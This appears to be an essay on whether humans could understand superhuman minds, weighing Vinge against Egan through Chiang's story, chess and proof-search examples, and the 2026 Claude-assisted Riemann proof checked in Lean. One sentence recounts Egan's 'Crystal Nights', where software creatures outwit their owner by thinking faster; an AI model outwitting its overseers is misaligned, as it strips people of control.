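People can also carry out a computer's calculations by hand. Alan Turing based the imaginary machine he described in 1936 on a human clerk who calculates with pencil and paper, looking at a few symbols at a time and following fixed rules. Egan suspected that something similar holds for understanding. He said that aliens a billion years older than humanity would have plenty to tell us, but that "given enough patience, and a very large notebook", people could come to grips with it.

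Egan claimed equality only for beings that have mastered abstract reasoning. One reader of the interview objected that earthworms also have neurons, so by the same argument they should be able to understand us. But nobody can teach a worm or a dog to follow an arbitrary set of written rules, however long the lessons last. Vinge's dog therefore shows a threshold below humans, while his argument depends on another one above them. Computing offers no example of a higher threshold, since nobody has found a physically possible machine that can calculate something a Turing-complete machine with unlimited time and memory cannot.

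### Following an idea and finding one

The analogy is weakest where Egan moves from calculating to understanding. Meta's largest Llama 3 language model contains 405 billion adjustable numbers and performs roughly 800 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word or piece of a word. A person who did one of these every second, without sleeping, would finish after about 25,000 years and still have no idea why the model produced that word. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with an imaginary man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, though he knows no Chinese.

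Turing completeness guarantees only that a person could carry out the steps. For Egan to be right, an idea must also divide into parts small enough for a person to grasp and put back together. Another reader, Harald Striepe, doubted this because understanding a complicated relationship means holding much of it in mind at once. Psychologists estimate that people can hold about four things in mind. A notebook doesn't remove this limit, because nobody can think about all its pages at the same time.

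Egan's best answer would be that people can fit more into each of the four things they hold in mind at once. A chess master sees a few familiar formations where a beginner sees thirty separate pieces. Mathematicians name a complicated object and, after some practice, reason with the name. This has worked for every part of mathematics so far, but it takes years of study, and nobody has shown that it would work for every idea that any mind could have.

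Finding an idea is a different problem from following it. A reader who signed as D pointed out that the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same hardware, but Rybka is about 400 rating points stronger, a ten-to-one advantage. A computer that runs Chessmaster can also run Rybka, but only after somebody has written the better program.

Finding a proof can be far harder than checking it. Suppose a proof is 100 characters long and uses an alphabet of 30 symbols. A mathematician might check it in a few minutes. Finding it by trying every possible string could mean going through more than 10¹⁴⁷ of them, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Mathematicians search far more cleverly than this, but a more intelligent mind could search better still. People might be able to follow everything such a mind told them, even if they could never have thought of it themselves.

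Another defence of Egan came from a reader who cited the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that if nobody could translate anything a creature said, nobody would have grounds for thinking it was speaking a language. This is a good reason to doubt that a mind could be completely incomprehensible, but it still allows for a being whose physics people couldn't understand even though they could follow its small talk.

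### Why speed may be enough

The strongest reply to Egan is consistent with his theory and rests on the exception he makes for events in real time. A mind like a human one but 1,000 times faster does a year's thinking in under nine hours. A thousand copies could do a thousand years' worth in the same time, if the work can be divided among them.

Suppose people can understand everything these copies produce, but need a week to absorb each day's results. After a year they will have understood the first 52 days of results and will be 313 days behind, and the backlog will still be growing. They could not predict what would happen next, which is all that a technological singularity requires. Egan recognizes the power of speed in "Crystal Nights", where software creatures outwit their owner by thinking millions of times faster than he does.

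There is already an example from mathematics of what copies can do. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that this took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents working in parallel. Even 2,000 agents would have worked a combined 176,000 hours, or 88 years of full-time work for one person. The comparison is rough because the agents probably repeated much of one another's work.

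A faster mind might also differ from a human one in more than speed. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), one participant mentioned Deep Blue, the chess computer that could look at billions of positions, and suggested that a faster mind could run simulations larger and more detailed than any a human can imagine. If so, Vinge's two kinds of superhumanity are the ends of a range.

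### Reading the science of other minds

In a one-page story in *Nature*, Chiang (2000) imagined a case between Vinge's and Egan's, in which people understand some of what superior minds discover, but slowly and at second hand. According to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*, Chiang renamed the story from "Catching Crumbs from the Table" to "The Evolution of Human Science" when he included it in a collection two years later.

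Ted Chiang's "The Evolution of Human Science" is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Discoveries now come from metahumans, people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before their brains began to form. Metahumans share their findings by digital neural transfer, which sends knowledge directly between brains. Ordinary brains cannot receive it, so journals for humans print translations, which even the most brilliant readers find puzzling. Vernor Vinge similarly guessed that superhuman minds would communicate at rates that speech and writing could not match.

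Human scientists have turned to interpreting metahuman research. Some study the translated papers, and experiments have recently confirmed one scholar's reading of ten-year-old work on the genetics of the immune system. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them. A third group monitors metahuman laboratories from a distance, and its members argue about the strange neutrinos coming from a particle collider under the Gobi Desert. Their portable neutrino detector is also a metahuman device, and they don't know how it works.

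The successful reading supports Egan, because patient people with many documents did eventually understand something, though they were ten years late and the metahumans had presumably moved on. Chiang's editorial writer acknowledges that some people compare this research to Native Americans researching bronze when European steel was already available. The writer answers that humans live in abundance and are not competing with metahumans, so the work is worthwhile for its own sake. The writer adds that it might also lead to a therapy that raises ordinary adults to the metahuman level, which metahumans may never think to look for.

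The therapy is hardest on parents. A child who receives it must use neural transfer from an early age or suffer something like being raised without language. Parents who allow the transfer watch their child become incomprehensible to them. Almost nobody chooses the therapy any more.

The editorial ends with a reminder that the inventors of the technology behind metahumans were "no smarter than we". This is true but only slightly comforting, because people can build something without understanding what it does, as the developers of neural networks have found.

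### The Riemann proof as a test

By November 2026 mathematicians had a real version of this problem. The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved that month, concerns prime numbers. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, then for every *x* above 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than

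√x · ln x / 8π

Up to a million, the formula gives about 78,628 primes and the true number is 78,498, so the error is about 130. Under the hypothesis, the error could be up to about 550. Computers had confirmed many cases like this one, but only a proof can cover every number.

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. The groups used several checking programs from different programmers, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false argument. One checker took just over three minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A person checking one line every ten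 seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years.

Lean uses a small central program, the kernel, to test each step against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this with AI models, which are "fuzzy and statistical".

But a checker cannot verify that the statement at the top of the file is the famous problem, so people have to read that part. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the statement matched the definition in the standard library and that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's usual axioms. Mathematicians could therefore be sure the hypothesis was true by understanding a short statement and its definitions, without understanding the argument.

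Some short statements can be proved only by extremely long proofs. If the length of a statement let us calculate the longest proof it could need, a computer could determine whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no general method can do this, so no such calculation is possible. In 2016, three computer scientists produced a 200-terabyte proof of a result about colouring whole numbers with two colours. If the Riemann hypothesis could be proved only at such length, people might have to accept it without ever seeing why it was true.

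Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines, which our imaginary reader could finish in about five weeks. In the announcement, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said he had a strong intuition that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". He had also said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Newspapers reported this as fact, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that he later said he was joking. He acknowledged that much of the original code was unnecessary.

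A shorter proof is not always easier to read. Sernau's team also published a version meant to show the reasoning more clearly, with about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two attempts to write the proof in ordinary mathematical language, which run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and no independent mathematician has yet reviewed either in full.

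Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has gone furthest towards explaining why the proof works. He sets out its basic argument in 15 steps, some of which link prime numbers to elliptic curves, which number theorists have studied for generations. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by something very large but cannot be very large themselves. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 can only be zero. His longer account, written with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

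These first two weeks favour Egan more than Vinge. The proof builds on known mathematics, and Rubinstein can explain its central idea. Alpöge's account of working with Claude also fits the difference between finding an idea and following it. He had guided the work towards Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses a tool from calculus that whole numbers lack, and Alpöge wanted to replace it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, roughly the square root of the size of the numbers involved. Alpöge thought this would astonish mathematicians, but then asked, "what else could it be?"

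A person can recognise one step of another mind's argument without mastering the whole. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admitted he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He warned that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

This is also an easy test for Egan's view, because Claude learned mathematics from human writing and its ideas were always likely to resemble human ideas. People may also have been close to a proof without Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a rival draft of some 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, although Masullo says it still has problems. Evidence for Vinge's strong superhumanity would be machines that kept using an idea to prove new theorems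 that passed every check, while mathematicians who had studied the idea for decades still could not say what it was.

### Understanding as the aim

Ten weeks before the Riemann proof, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. They accepted that AI could solve major problems but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new insight. Mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until it fitted into a textbook, and some of its ideas would eventually become tools that everybody uses.

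AI companies can now produce solutions without that insight reaching anyone. The medallists thought AI-conceived ideas would "never become fully alive" unless willing mathematicians developed them, and warned that a fast enough stream of true statements could damage mathematics. Their worry does not depend on whether Vinge or Egan is right. Egan's notebook requires patience, and the medallists complained that companies rush out results and leave no time for it.

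Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that these objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, already fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. It may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof, and Nguyen did not think this was necessarily a fault.

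Nguyen is right that no single person has to understand a whole proof. But the mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups each understood the part they wrote, and others could ask them about it. When Alpöge posted his files, they included parts, supplied by Claude, that nobody understood. Rubinstein and others are now working through those parts, as Chiang's scientists do with the metahuman papers, but with the great advantage that Lean can check every step of their reading.

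They also want to do it, because this is the most famous theorem in their subject. It is less clear who will do the same for the thousandth machine proof, or who will train people to do it. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians who rely on AI may lose the direct experience of understanding. A student usually gets that experience by struggling with a problem for months, and it is tempting to stop when a machine can solve the problem in an afternoon.
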